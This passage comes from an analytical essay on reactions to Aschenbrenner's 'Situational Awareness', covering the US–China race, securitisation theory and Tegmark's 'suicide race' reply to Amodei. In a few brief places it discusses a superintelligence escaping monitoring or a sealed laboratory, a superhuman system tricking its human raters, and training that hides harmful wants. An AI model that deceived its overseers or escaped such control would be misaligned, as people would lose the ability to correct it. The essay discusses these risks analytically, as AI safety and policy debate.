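Even inside the band, the case for racing depends on other premises. In his companion piece, Mowshowitz called Aschenbrenner's view the "buffer theory of alignment" and pointed out that it treats time at the end, when researchers have the most capable systems to help them, as far more valuable than time now. If early work is nearly as good, the government could pay for more of it today. Mowshowitz put the chance at 60 percent that a solution, if people can find one, will need time near the end. Someone must also know when to stop, but it may be impossible to tell which new system will be the first that could take over, and he suspected that a pause can be used only once. Finally, leaders have to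 be sure enough of their lead to use it up.

By Mowshowitz's own estimates, the band is wider than his argument suggests. He put the chance of solving alignment at about 10 percent with little time, and at perhaps 40 percent with several extra years, large resources and the right attitude. That thirty-point gain would be worth taking if it had no downsides.

Forcing a race to gain the longer lead uses up calendar time beforehand, and the extra lead may never appear because China may speed up in response. Solving alignment also wouldn't guarantee survival. Mowshowitz gave about a 75 percent chance of things working out if people had aligned superintelligence under control and could consult it about what to do next. Multiplying his figures gives a good outcome about 30 percent of the time with the long lead and 7 or 8 percent without it. He warned that his estimates were loose and inconsistent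 with each other, so these results are unreliable. But he also wrote that he would be thrilled with a plan that was 90 percent likely to work and would settle for substantially less. His objection to Aschenbrenner is partly that racing gives up too much for the lead it might bring.

### How hopeless the alternatives are

Mowshowitz's other main disagreement is about whether America has to race at all. He thought it 60 percent likely that there was no good deal to make with China, and 80 percent likely that none would be made, since the governments might fail to agree even if a good deal existed. He noted that America has a history of wrecking very good offers. That still leaves a 20 percent chance of a deal, which justifies a lot of diplomacy if the alternative may kill everyone.

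When Patel asked why the two countries couldn't cooperate, Aschenbrenner said cooperation would be great but wouldn't happen, and that he was describing the world rather than recommending anything. He repeated his objection that breaking out of a treaty would be too easy. In *Situational Awareness* he also argues that the nuclear non-proliferation regime worked because American military power ultimately stood behind it, and that no other path has been shown to work.

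Mowshowitz replied that breakout may not be so easy, because data centres are large physical structures and there might be ways to monitor them. He thought there was at least a 50 percent chance that an agreement could in theory hold, though he admitted he had no foolproof plan. MIRI later attempted such a plan, with proposals for tracking chips and inspecting data centres. Mowshowitz called it "completely and utterly crazy" not to try very hard for an agreement if one believed anything like what Aschenbrenner believed.

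Mowshowitz was also unimpressed by Aschenbrenner's plan to win the race first and then offer China its "slice of the galaxy". He thought Chinese leaders would find this humiliating and would have to trust a rival that could by then do anything to them, though he would still make the offer if America got that far. He also found it odd that Aschenbrenner was so hopeful about cooperating with allies but saw so little chance of cooperating with anyone else.

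Mowshowitz and Aschenbrenner disagreed most sharply over whether to share alignment research. Aschenbrenner agreed with Patel that it might have to be secret, since techniques that make an AI obey the American constitution would also make one obey the Communist Party. Mowshowitz thought secrecy would guarantee an all-out race and gain America almost nothing. If China can steal American secrets, it will steal the alignment work along with everything else, and if it can't, Aschenbrenner expects it to lose anyway. Mowshowitz is surely right about this. Secrecy also has another drawback, because if China did finish first, Americans would badly want its system to be aligned.

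Racing looks sensible only to someone who is optimistic about alignment and pessimistic about deals. Mowshowitz said he would change many of his conclusions if he shared Aschenbrenner's view of alignment. If he shared only the pessimism about deals, he would largely despair and look for the least bad option rather than start cheering for the Project.

### The decision-theory objection

Mowshowitz suspected that much of the disagreement was philosophical. He thought Aschenbrenner was reasoning by causal decision theory, under which you choose the act with the best effects and take as given anything your act does not cause. Suppose two countries each get 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country gets one more point by racing than by holding back, whatever the other does. If both reason this way, they both race and get 1 point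 each, when they could have had 3.

Under functional decision theory, you instead consider what happens if everyone who reasons as you do reaches the same conclusion. Suppose there is a probability *s* that the rival's leaders reason as you do and so make the same choice. If they do, you gain two points by holding back, because you get 3 instead of 1. If they don't, you lose one point. Holding back is better when 2*s* is greater than 1 − *s*, or when *s* is above one third.

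When Mowshowitz says that a certain type of thinking may be causing the race, he means treating the other side's choice as fixed. Two governments that both think this way will race, and each will take the other's racing as proof that it was right.

I don't think this argument, in its pure form, applies very far to real states. It is strongest when two agents use the same reasoning and know it, as two copies of a computer program might. The US and Chinese governments are large bureaucracies with different leaders and different fears, and they keep secrets from each other. The threshold for *s* also rises with the stakes. If a country that holds back alone gets −10 instead of 0, and a rival that reasons differently is certain to race, then *s* has to be above 85 percent. Aschenbrenner thinks that losing would be at least that bad. Mowshowitz says of the problem, "I have seen the decision theory,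 it can be done", but he does not show how two governments would do it.

A more ordinary version of this point needs no new decision theory. China can see American data centres, export controls and speeches, and it adjusts its plans in response. A careful causal reasoner would take that effect into account too. Governments can also deliberately make their choices depend on each other by agreeing to small steps that each can check before taking the next. So Aschenbrenner could keep his decision theory and still be wrong to treat the Chinese effort as something America must expect but cannot influence.

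### What other safety researchers said about China

Many of the reactions Mowshowitz collected praised the essay but rejected its advice. Oliver Habryka thought much of the analysis was quite good, but called racing China to AGI one of the worst things anyone could try to achieve.

Richard Ngo, a former colleague of Aschenbrenner's at OpenAI, thought a reckless race was far less inevitable than "Situational Awareness" made it seem. He wrote that the United States and China were not yet in a second Cold War, and that as events got stranger, their frightened leaders might come to feel that they were all caught in the same dangerous situation. Aschenbrenner's answer to such hopes is that China will never be willing to play it safe. A commenter was also unconvinced by Ngo, arguing that Washington had been treating China as an adversary since about 2010 and that Beijing was not going to back down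 to be nice.

The journalist Kelsey Piper treated spying and racing as separate questions. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had told Aschenbrenner that his worries about Chinese espionage were racist. Piper found that outrageous, but she found it equally outrageous to start an arms race because the other side might win one. She wanted laboratories with a strong safety culture and hard international work to avoid a second Cold War. Aschenbrenner doesn't object to a strong safety culture, but he doesn't think the international work will succeed.

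Jeffrey Ladish raised the possibility that a nuclear power might bomb a rival's data centres if it believed the rival was close to AI that could improve itself, and he thought this gave countries a reason to coordinate beforehand. Aschenbrenner had conceded to Patel that first strikes would be very tempting, and expected governments to protect their data centres by threatening nuclear retaliation. Mowshowitz was a little less worried, because he thought progress was gradual and nobody knew exactly how close anyone else was. There might therefore never be a clear moment when a country had to strike or lose its chance, though he was less sure about Taiwan.

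Bogdan Ionut Cirstea wished that Aschenbrenner had begun with how much there is to gain, as Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, had done in a talk. Drexler used a toy model in which each doubling of a country's resources is worth the same to it. If taking everything would make a country about a billion times richer, it would gain thirty doublings, while settling for half would give it twenty-nine. Trying to take everything is then foolish if it carries more than a one in thirty chance of leaving the country no richer than today, and far more foolish if losing means extinction. Aschenbrenner also expects enormous abundance, but he fears domination by China rather than a smaller share, and the model doesn't account for that fear.

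Aaron Bergman defended him in part. He thought that people in and around effective altruism, a movement many AI safety advocates belong to, recoil too quickly from anything that sounds nationalist. He argued that it could be true, from a perfectly impartial point of view, that the Chinese Communist Party must not win.

David Manheim thought the geopolitics was the weakest part of the essay. Aschenbrenner hedged carefully about when AGI would arrive but told a single story about what governments would do. In that story, officials understand AGI well enough to take over the laboratories but never notice that they are likely to lose control of what they build. Aschenbrenner would reply that officials who understood the danger would also understand what they stood to gain. That may be so, but it is a guess about politics, and those seem to have been his worst guesses. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*,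 Dubach looked back at the essay's dated forecasts and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions.

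## The charge that the essay would help cause the race it predicted

Aschenbrenner told Patel that he was describing the world rather than recommending anything. But some safety advocates thought "Situational Awareness" was dangerous as well as mistaken, because governments can read forecasts about themselves and act on them. If American officials come to believe that a race with China is inevitable, they will prepare for one. Chinese officials will see the preparations and make their own, and the two countries may end up in a race that neither would otherwise have run.

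Deogin (2024) made this charge at length in *Against Aschenbrenner*, posted on 15 July, about six weeks after the essay came out. Deogin calls Aschenbrenner's account "performative", meaning that it makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. Deogin is an anagram of Gideon, and the post also appears on LessWrong under gideonf, Gideon Futerman's handle. Futerman's Effective Altruism Forum profile lists slowing AI as part of his work.

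### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Futerman relies on securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book. According to the theory, nothing is a security issue by nature. Somebody with authority securitises an issue by presenting it as a threat to the survival of a state, or of something else the audience wants to protect, and proposing extraordinary measures in response. This works only if the audience agrees.

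Suppose that country A builds a coal power plant near its border with country B, and the pollution kills ten of B's citizens in an average year. Nobody would expect B to bomb the plant. If A instead fires a missile into B and kills five people, bombing the launch site becomes a realistic option, even though fewer people died. So the number of deaths doesn't seem to decide what counts as a security matter. But the example doesn't show that rhetoric decides it either, because a missile also reveals hostile intent, and a second one may follow.

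Futerman's real examples are better. Governments locked people in their homes because of Covid but did nothing similar for many other diseases. The United States used far more surveillance and policing against Islamic terrorism than against white nationalist terrorism. Futerman accepts that material facts make some issues easier to securitise, but thinks the way people present them is decisive. One reader doubted this and suggested that military and economic incentives might matter as much or more.

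Securitising an issue changes what a government is willing to consider. Most technologies stay in ordinary politics, where officials weigh benefits against drawbacks and people with different values argue about the result. Futerman thinks that technical standards, tests of dangerous abilities, the companies' own safety policies and better protection against theft can all go forward through ordinary politics. Something like the Project probably couldn't, because it would need priority over nearly all other government spending.

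### Sears on why states fail to protect humanity

People can also securitise a threat to something larger than a state, such as the West, socialism or all of humanity. Buzan and Wæver called this macrosecuritisation. Nathan Sears, a political scientist, applied the idea to dangers that could end civilisation.

Sears asked why states do so little about such dangers. His abstract, reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, gives the great powers the central role because no world government exists to act for humanity. They hear competing arguments: that the technology threatens everybody, so governments must restrain themselves together, and that a rival threatens the nation, so the government must stay ahead. Macrosecuritisation, or treating the technology as a threat to all humanity, fails when governments fear the rival more than they fear the common danger.

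One of his case studies is the attempt between 1942 and 1946 to bring atomic energy under international control, which ended with the failure of the Baruch Plan. The Soviets would not agree to stop building a bomb until the Americans had given theirs up. Each government worried more about losing an arms race than about what the weapon might do to the world. The security establishment no longer listened to scientists who had pressed for international control.

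The response to the ozone hole is one of the successes. Scientists persuaded governments that certain industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light, and in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 governments agreed to phase out those chemicals. Futerman also counts the responses to nuclear winter, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons as at least partial successes.

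These successes are less encouraging for AI than they look. Making more refrigerants would not have helped a country conquer a rival, so countries in the ozone agreement did not face the temptation to cheat that Aschenbrenner describes. Biological weapons are a closer match, but the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against them and secretly kept a large weapons programme. Atomic energy most resembles superintelligence as Aschenbrenner imagines it, and the attempt at an agreement on it failed.

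Sears also names three conditions that determine which account of a danger prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how much influence each account's supporters have at home, and what political leaders believe about the threat. An essay by a former OpenAI employee might affect the supporters' influence and the leaders' beliefs, but it can't do much about the balance of power. If an unstable balance of power causes both the nationalist language and the failure to cooperate, changing the language may not improve cooperation.

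Futerman made his use of Sears look weaker than it was by arguing from definition. Sears defines macrosecuritisation failure as a case where someone with a reasonable claim to authority warns of a danger to humanity, but states do not respond well enough to deal with it. Futerman wrote that if national securitisation leads to this failure, it is "definitionally" dangerous. A commenter replied, "You can't prove facts about the world by definition." Such a failure is bad by definition, but only historical evidence can show that nationalist framing causes one. Futerman agreed that he had worded the point poorly and that the causal claim was the one to dispute. He also found the definition imprecise, since governments might act effectively without ever accepting that humanity was at stake.

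### What the word counts show

*Against Aschenbrenner* uses word counts to classify "Situational Awareness" as nationalist. In the essay, "national security" appears 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of the seven uses of "existential", one clearly refers to the risk AI poses to humanity, and three refer to an "existential race" with China.

Such small counts can't show much. "National security" appears about once every 1,600 words in a text of 50,000 words, and Futerman doesn't compare that rate with other writing on AI policy. The counts also miss passages that make the same point in different words. For example, Aschenbrenner has a chapter on losing control of superintelligence, but most of it is about how training methods fail, which he can explain without mentioning humanity.

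The three slogans that sum up Aschenbrenner's position, which he calls "AGI realism", are better evidence. Two are about treating superintelligence as a security question and keeping the United States in front. Only the third, "We must not screw it up", concerns a danger that everyone shares. He also writes that he worries most about China or another adversary stealing an automated AI researcher just before the intelligence explosion. Futerman concludes that Aschenbrenner sees China, rather than the explosion, as the threat. That's a little unfair, since Aschenbrenner fears theft partly because it would use up the time for safety work. But an official who remembers only the slogans won't know that, and Mowshowitz had also warned that the essay was easy to mistake for a simple call to race.

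Another commenter objected that Aschenbrenner cares about national security as a means of protecting humanity's future. Aschenbrenner had, after all, written that he favours democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are. Futerman replied that the motive makes little difference. Liberalism, communism and Christianity all claim to improve the world for everyone, he argued, but during the Cold War competition between such causes looked much like ordinary national rivalry. If Aschenbrenner persuades Washington to treat China as the threat, the policies will be the same as a nationalist would get.

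### How the belief could make itself true

The process starts when American officials accept that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world. They then see being first as necessary for national survival, and anything that slows the work as a danger to the country. The government makes the research secret, and people who raise doubts lose their influence over it. China can't see the research, but it can see the enormous spending on chips and power stations, so it has good reason to assume the worst and begin a crash programme of its own. The Americans then take that programme as proof that they were right.

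By this point, even a country that is well ahead may not slow down. Aschenbrenner wants a long lead so that leaders can use part of it for safety. Futerman answers that officials will build the Project only if they believe that coming second would be fatal, and that they would have to set that belief aside before using the lead for anything but winning. They would also have to know that they were ahead. Around 1960 many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, when the United States had more long-range missiles. A government that thinks its survival depends on winning can even race without a real competitor, as the United States did when it continued the Manhattan Project after the Nazi bomb programme, the project's original justification, had failed.

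This is the strongest part of the post because it challenges the one reason someone worried only about alignment had for wanting an American lead. The two precedents make it hard to assume that a two-year lead would allow anything like two years of safety work, though they don't prove that officials could never relax.

Futerman also thinks that treating AI as a matter of national security could make AGI arrive sooner. If AGI costs ten or a hundred times more than Aschenbrenner expected, only a very large government programme could pay for it, and a government would have to be frightened to start one. Without that fear, governments might lose little by pausing, since they would be giving up a huge expense they may never have wanted. However, this assumes that private companies can't or won't pay. Aschenbrenner expected AI revenue to explode as companies built trillion-dollar clusters, and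 if he was right, most of the money would come whether or not the US government was afraid.

Like Ladish, Futerman worries that a nuclear power might attack before a rival's lead becomes decisive. China would presumably see the Project coming, given its size. If China understood what superintelligence could do, it would have a motive to strike first, and if it didn't, America would have much less reason to race. In the strategy game *Intelligence Rising*, war seems to be the default outcome for similar reasons. Yet Futerman finds some hope in this situation because both governments benefit if neither breaks deterrence, and neither has superintelligence yet, whereas in 1946 the Americans would have had to give up a weapon they already had.

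### Whether the essay could wake China

A LessWrong reader argued that if Aschenbrenner was right about everything, publishing his essay on the open internet was very dangerous, because it was just as likely to help China. The reader thought China might well act faster and more competently than the United States once it made AI a priority. The reader also argued that the United States could not hide the Project, because everyone would notice if the best researchers disappeared to New Mexico for three years.

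Patel had raised this problem with Aschenbrenner, who acknowledged a tough trade-off and hoped that more Americans than Chinese would read the essay. Richard Hanania, a political writer from outside the safety movement, thought Aschenbrenner was very likely right about the readership but had missed the danger. He argued that if American policymakers come to assume that AI is mainly a national security question, their Chinese counterparts may start to think the same way, even if Xi Jinping never reads the essay.

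Hanania sorts the possibilities by two questions, assuming that superintelligence is only a few years away:

| | Alignment is solvable in time | Alignment is not solvable in time |
|---|---|---|
| **China pays little attention to AI** | America has no reason to slow down and gets the benefits | America can slow down on its own |
| **China makes AI a priority** | America should lock down its laboratories and race | America needs a deal with China, and without one even winning may doom everyone |

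Aschenbrenner's advice suits a world in which America is in a race and alignment is easy. But America would rather not be in a race whether alignment is easy or hard, so an essay that helps cause one does harm either way.

Hanania's evidence that China follows Western ideas comes mostly from other fields. Communism came from the West, as did much of the thinking behind China's market reforms and one-child policy. American enthusiasts for genetic engineering had predicted that a pragmatic China would breed a generation of geniuses. But when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui produced the first gene-edited baby, Western scientists and ethicists were appalled, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Hanania's explanation is that officials often take their cues from their peers and do what seems appropriate for their position, rather than working out what would make their country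 most powerful. He also recalls the political scientist John Mearsheimer saying that he went to China and told people there that conflict with America was practically inevitable. Hanania thought this was an almost perfect example of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Gene editing may be a poor guide to AI, since genetically enhanced children would take decades to make a country stronger. China also had plenty of other signs by June 2024 that AI was important. The United States had been restricting its access to advanced chips since 2022, and Aschenbrenner expected trillion-dollar clusters to alert Beijing even without his essay. Hanania thought the clusters might do so too late to matter if superintelligence was only two or three years away. He recommended improving security at the laboratories quietly. He was also more hopeful than most that China would agree to slow down if that proved best,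 since officials who copy American alarm might copy American caution too.

In a discussion of whether people should talk openly about AI undermining nuclear deterrence, one commenter disagreed that silence was safer, arguing that war becomes less likely when all sides understand the basic strategic situation. The commenter also doubted that such talk would do much to speed up a race.

Some readers disliked how the essay tried to persuade. One accepted much of Aschenbrenner's analysis but felt that he was trying to make a story come true by telling it. This reader complained of hints that a small elite already knew the truth, that early believers could still get rich, and that the geopolitical outcome was "inevitable". When someone replied that such things are fine to say if they are true, the reader imagined a trading firm that responds to every question about its finances with praise for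 its engineers that might be accurate but wouldn't answer the question.

### Whether dominance provokes resistance

In early 2025 a student of international relations extended the charge to Amodei. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released its R1 model, and Amodei had defended export controls on the ground that they might produce a "unipolar world", in which only the United States and its allies had the most powerful AI. He thought a temporary lead might become a durable one. The student used Aschenbrenner's term, "AGI realism", for the position the two men shared, and predicted that it would provoke counterbalancing, in which states build up their own strength or band together because another state is becoming too powerful. The student expected rivals to resist more strongly if America sought a larger lead.

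The student supports this with power transition theory, which holds that war is most likely when a rising power challenges the dominant one, as Germany did before 1914. The student admits that scholars dispute the theory. Aschenbrenner could also cite it, because if the danger comes when the challenger catches up, that seems to be a reason to stay far ahead. Counterbalancing is a more serious problem for him in the years before America has its decisive advantage, when resistance can still succeed.

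The student also doubts that a lead would give America the control it wants. Aschenbrenner's main example of a technological advantage is the Gulf War. But the United States spent $2.3 trillion on the war in Afghanistan, a country with an economy less than a thousandth the size of its own, and the Taliban still returned to power. Most wars are like the one in Afghanistan, because governments commit only part of their strength to them. Even in the 1990s, when it had no serious rival, America could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons. The student fears that if America alienated its allies and cut its ties with China, it would have only military force left to make others follow its AI safety rules.

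That could mean living with something like the Cold War, when false alarms brought the world close to nuclear war. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent a year, and each year is independent, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Aschenbrenner expects the most dangerous period to be much shorter, and five years at the same annual rate would give a risk of about 5 percent. The annual risk during an intelligence explosion might be far higher than 1 percent.

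The student would treat particular dangers as security threats, such as the unrestricted release of dangerous models or the integration of AI into weapons, rather than all AI progress. Export controls could continue alongside trade and joint safety research. But the student concedes that America has probably gone too far in treating AI as a security issue to turn back. The student also accepts that if there is a sharp break between very capable AI and superintelligence, an American victory would clearly be better than a Chinese one, though America might have too little time to use its victory well. This is a large concession, because Aschenbrenner expects something very like such a break.

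### Whether governments would act for humanity

If national framing is dangerous, the natural alternative is to present superintelligence as a threat to humanity, but governments may not listen. Uchaev (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, found that none of the many attempts to present nuclear weapons or climate change this way had succeeded. Futerman, however, counts nuclear non-proliferation as a partial success for the idea that the bomb threatened everyone. Aschenbrenner also calls it a success, but he credits American military power. These different readings make it hard to draw a lesson for AI from non-proliferation.

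*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work to examine why countries adopted nuclear weapons and then kept them. One reason, according to the author's forum post *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, is that people disagreed at the time about whether the bomb threatened humanity's existence. The author thinks this may also apply to AI. If it does, advocates have to convince governments that the danger is real before they can ask them to put humanity first.

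Futerman thinks this may be easier for AI than it was for climate change. A moratorium on AI would affect far fewer people than giving up fossil fuels, and the leading AI companies would find it awkward to deny the danger as oil companies did, because they have already said publicly that their products might cause human extinction. AI safety advocates are also well funded, and some hold influential posts in government and research institutes, whereas many of the atomic scientists began campaigning only after they had lost their access.

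A commenter who was coming round to Aschenbrenner's view was worried about the coming US election. In July 2024 Donald Trump looked likely to return to power with JD Vance, who seemed to regard AI safety as a left-wing cause. The commenter thought national security officials might be the only people who could persuade Republicans to take AI risk seriously, and asked what was left except Aschenbrenner's approach if neither a pause nor an appeal to humanity was going to work.

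Futerman was also pessimistic about what a second Trump administration would do, but he thought national securitisation was among the worst of the remaining options. Republicans care about other things too, and ordinary regulation does not require declaring an emergency. The commenter expected that outreach to security officials would lead more or less inevitably to an AI Manhattan Project. If that's right, it supports Futerman's view, because safety advocates could not use the security establishment's influence without also getting the race.

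### If the race is coming anyway

The critic who had defended Aschenbrenner's motives thought Futerman was treating a question of incentives as a choice between stories. Aschenbrenner predicts a race because each side would gain so much by breaking a treaty, and describing the situation differently wouldn't change that. *Against Aschenbrenner* had accused him of dismissing a pause with the words "they are clearly not the way", so the critic quoted Aschenbrenner's paragraph on why a treaty would be unstable. Futerman admitted he had somehow missed it.

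He still thought the paragraph proved too little, because states that care most about their own safety might prefer a stable agreement to a contest they could lose. And even if every treaty would collapse, it wouldn't follow that anyone should promote national securitisation. Futerman called that inference the biggest mistake people made in responding to him, because it ignores ordinary regulation and the possibility that governments could recognise a common danger without signing a treaty. This is a good reply to Aschenbrenner's supporters, but it doesn't remove the incentive to race, because a government that believes it can gain a decisive military advantage will not be satisfied with technical standards.

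How much harm the essay could do depends on how likely a race was without it. If an all-out Chinese effort was already 90 percent likely, the essay could raise the chance by ten points at most. If it was only 20 percent likely, the essay could make an unlikely race almost certain. Aschenbrenner seems to believe something like the first figure and Hanania something like the second. Futerman doesn't give a figure, but he says that AI had a history as a technology of national supremacy well before 2024, which makes it harder to blame one essay for the race.

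Another objection is that governments could not build a new international order by 2027, and Futerman has some sympathy for it. He replies that the Baruch Plan took only a year to draw up and negotiate, and that a temporary pause could provide more time. The Baruch Plan is an awkward example, since the negotiations failed.

He also concedes that his argument won't persuade someone who is confident that cooperation is very difficult, that alignment is fairly easy, and that an American lead matters more than anything else. Unless one holds all three views, he thinks, Aschenbrenner should have met a much higher standard of proof, because the essay risked making a race more likely. An anonymous scholar told him that Aschenbrenner "had a choice between making a large impact and making a positive one", and chose the large one.

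Futerman expected most of the essay's influence to depend on whether AI safety advocates supported it. "Situational Awareness" had convinced one reader that national security was probably the most promising route, but that reader felt "a little chastened" after reading Futerman's post. Another still leaned towards Aschenbrenner's view after many hours of thought but was highly uncertain. In the comments, Futerman wrote that people connected to American politics had told him the essay's effect might be worse than he had feared. That November a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, though it may not have got the idea from Aschenbrenner.

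## Max Tegmark's reply to Amodei: a race that both sides lose

Futerman feared that talk of a race would push two governments into racing, while Max Tegmark argued that neither could win. Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where his group has worked on AI safety since 2017. He also heads the Future of Life Institute, best known for its 2023 call to pause the training of the largest AI models. *The Hopium Wars*, his reply to Amodei's entente passage, appeared in October 2024, the same month as "Machines of Loving Grace". "Hopium" is slang for false hope taken like a drug.

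Tegmark claimed that Amodei's entente strategy was against US national security interests, whatever one's ethics or geopolitical preferences. The strategy calls for "scaling quickly", which Tegmark took to mean racing to build AGI. If the West does that, he argued, China almost certainly will too, and both sides will almost certainly cut corners on safety to get ahead. In his view, AGI will then arrive before anyone knows how to control it, so the country that builds it first will lose control of it, and coming second will not protect the other. He called this a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes, unlike an ordinary arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser.

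Tegmark's argument holds whether AGI arrives by 2027 or later, as long as it arrives before a way to control it. He thought AGI would very likely come first if companies simply kept scaling. Engineers learned to build aircraft before they could build a mechanical bird, and he thought AI companies were likewise building thinking machines without understanding how brains work. Control had proved harder than many researchers expected.

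Tegmark also criticized most of what companies called alignment. He thought it mainly trained language models not to say bad things, rather than not to want them, and he compared this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He expected the first AGI to be a hybrid, a language model connected to long-term memory, databases and programs that run code, and he thought there was almost no research on controlling hybrids. One sympathetic reader believed that hybrids would be easier to control, because a second program can read everything the model stores in memory and all the code it tries to run, but conceded that a superintelligence would probably still escape. This safeguard might not last long if an intelligence explosion follows soon after AGI.

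### The challenge to publish a plan

Tegmark challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for aligning or controlling a hybrid AGI. He wrote that a company would be lying if it claimed its plan was too valuable to show competitors, because if it lost the race, it would much rather have its competitors control their AGI than see uncontrolled machines take over the Earth.

Several readers took up the challenge. One commenter, Noosphere89, proposed training the system on large artificial datasets that illustrate human values, before or while it becomes powerful, because a system that is already superhuman might trick the people rating it. Another commenter wanted the system to stop before any major action, think through the likely results, and compare them with its current goals and a written code of ethics. The program around the model would also keep reminding it that it is a helpful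 and cautious assistant.

Tegmark replied to Noosphere89 that the other commenter's plan contained no theorems, no proofs and no numerical limit on the risk. Regulators insist on such limits for aircraft and nuclear reactors, and he thought it would be crazy to launch AGI without them. Noosphere89 preferred combining several imperfect safeguards, and doubted that anyone could prove much about a system that acts in the open world. The other commenter pointed out that no industry had ever claimed a proof of safety, only sufficient arguments, calculations and evidence. But he agreed that his plan was only the start of a safety case, and that a sane world would forbid launching a self-teaching AGI until researchers had tested such plans in closed environments.

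So Tegmark received plans, but none that the people proposing them thought sufficient. His claim about secrecy fared worse. The second commenter had withheld parts of his own work because explaining how to align such agents involves explaining how to build them, and he didn't want to speed up the race. A company could stay silent for the same honest reason.

### Whether one country can save itself by stopping

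Tegmark took his advice from the film *WarGames*, in which a computer concludes that "the only winning move is not to play". A commenter objected that the winning move is agreement. If any finished AGI would ruin everybody, stopping is never the worse choice for the United States, but it saves nobody unless China stops too. A government that believed Tegmark would therefore have some reason to stop its own companies and a far more urgent reason to get its rival to do the same.

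Tegmark thought restraint could begin without a treaty. He argued that the American government and the Chinese Communist Party would each be foolish to let a domestic company build something that could overthrow them. Each would therefore forbid uncontrollable AGI at home out of self-interest, and both would then want to impose the same rule on everyone else. He said they had not done this yet because leaders did not understand what they stood to lose. He blamed a well-funded disinformation campaign, which he likened to those for tobacco and leaded gasoline.

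One reader answered that some leaders would accept a chance of losing control if the alternative was the other side taking over. Either government could also set strict standards for consumer products while secretly building AGI for its armed forces. The reader thought Tegmark's plan could work if both governments knew that AGI was very likely uncontrollable, but that was the point in dispute. Otherwise, each government would have to trust that the other's rules applied to everyone, which takes international cooperation. This objection seems right. Tegmark's premises make a good case for an agreement with inspections, but a much weaker one for expecting each country to stop by itself.

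One commenter argued that if the United States was highly confident that China would pursue AGI regardless, racing might be its best option even if an AI takeover was very likely. He complained that the essay made no progress on the two most important questions: how likely AGI is to take over, and how likely China is to race if the United States does not.

Tegmark said, with little evidence, that China's leaders if anything seemed more worried about extinction than Western leaders did. One reader, Noosphere89, found the evidence for this fairly weak. Another, Akash, asked Tegmark to imagine that China was plainly rushing towards AGI with worse safety plans than America's. Akash argued that the United States would then have to either try to get there first, which is essentially the entente strategy, or hold back and hope, though Akash didn't think there was enough evidence to say this was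 happening. Tegmark repeated that each country would abstain from the race out of self-interest, and did not say what would make him support the entente.

Fear of AGI would not necessarily make people stop either. A commenter described someone who expects to build AGI safely inside a sealed laboratory, measure how dangerous it is, and only then decide whether to release it or what treaties to propose. Telling this person that AGI is more dangerous may make him race harder, because he will be more anxious to study it before an enemy has it. To stop, he would have to believe that AGI could escape from the laboratory.

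### Extinction against permanent dictatorship

Noosphere89 suggested that people may disagree about the entente because they disagree about which disaster is more likely. He said Amodei put the chance of catastrophe from AI at 5 to 25 percent, and guessed that Amodei put the chance of permanent authoritarian rule at 50 to 75 percent if nobody acted to prevent it. Someone with those estimates could agree with much of what Tegmark says about control and still want to race.

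In an invented example, extinction counts as a loss of 1 and permanent authoritarian rule as a loss of 0.5, and racing cuts the chance of authoritarian rule from 40 percent to 10 percent. The benefit is 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15, so racing reduces the total expected loss only if it adds less than 15 percentage points to the risk of extinction. If that risk starts at 10 percent, the expected loss falls from 0.30 to 0.25 when racing raises the risk to 20 percent, but grows to 0.35 when racing raises it to 30 percent. Someone who thinks permanent dictatorship is almost as bad as extinction, with a loss of 0.9, would accept up to 27 extra percentage points of extinction risk.

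Another commenter pointed out that the two dangers are connected, because AI can only keep a dictator in power if somebody controls the AI. He wrote this as a formula:

P(permanent authoritarian rule) = P(such rule, if people keep control) × P(people keep control)

The two camps might agree that dictatorship is likely if people keep control, and disagree only about whether they will. That would help Tegmark's case, because if there is an 80 percent chance that people lose control, the chance of permanent authoritarian rule can't be more than 20 percent. With the same invented losses, removing that danger completely would justify at most 10 extra percentage points of extinction risk. The original figure of 40 percent is possible only if people have at least a 40 percent chance of staying in control, which Tegmark might well reject.

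Tegmark himself answered that even someone who thinks dictatorship far more likely than extinction would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. He wanted both countries to build increasingly powerful AI that they could control. They would still deter each other with nuclear weapons, as they do today, so neither would have an incentive to conquer the other. The example leaves out this third option, which would be better than the other two if both countries took it.

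Tegmark's safety standards would do less to prevent dictatorship within a country. Aschenbrenner feared obedient robot police and near-perfect lie detectors, which are frightening because somebody controls them. The standards would keep a Chinese company from building an AI system that could overthrow the Communist Party, but they wouldn't obviously stop the party from using controllable systems on its citizens.

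An American victory might not remove the danger of authoritarian rule either. One reader asked who would control a superhuman AI in Washington, and feared that the United States would remain a democracy only if the president chose to keep it one. If racing in the invented example cut the chance of authoritarian rule by just 10 percentage points, because the winner might become authoritarian too, it would justify only 5 extra points of extinction risk.

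### Whether tool AI is a different kind of AI

Tegmark called his alternative "tool AI", which he defined as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals. He thought it could deliver almost everything people were excited about, including new medicines, fewer road deaths, cleaner energy and personal tutoring. He wanted countries to move ahead at full speed with any tool that met national safety standards, as they do with medicines and aircraft. The rules would be stricter for more dangerous tools, just as they are stricter for fentanyl than for hammers.

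AGI would fail these standards until a company could show, with numbers, that it was controllable. Tegmark noted that a jet engine must have a failure rate below 0.0001 percent per hour, and a nuclear reactor a meltdown risk below 0.0001 percent per year. The rules would also cover the development of potentially uncontrollable AGI, as they already cover biological research that could start a pandemic. He expected the profits from controllable AGI to give companies a strong incentive to solve the problem, and he thought a solution would be worth the wait if it took a couple of decades.

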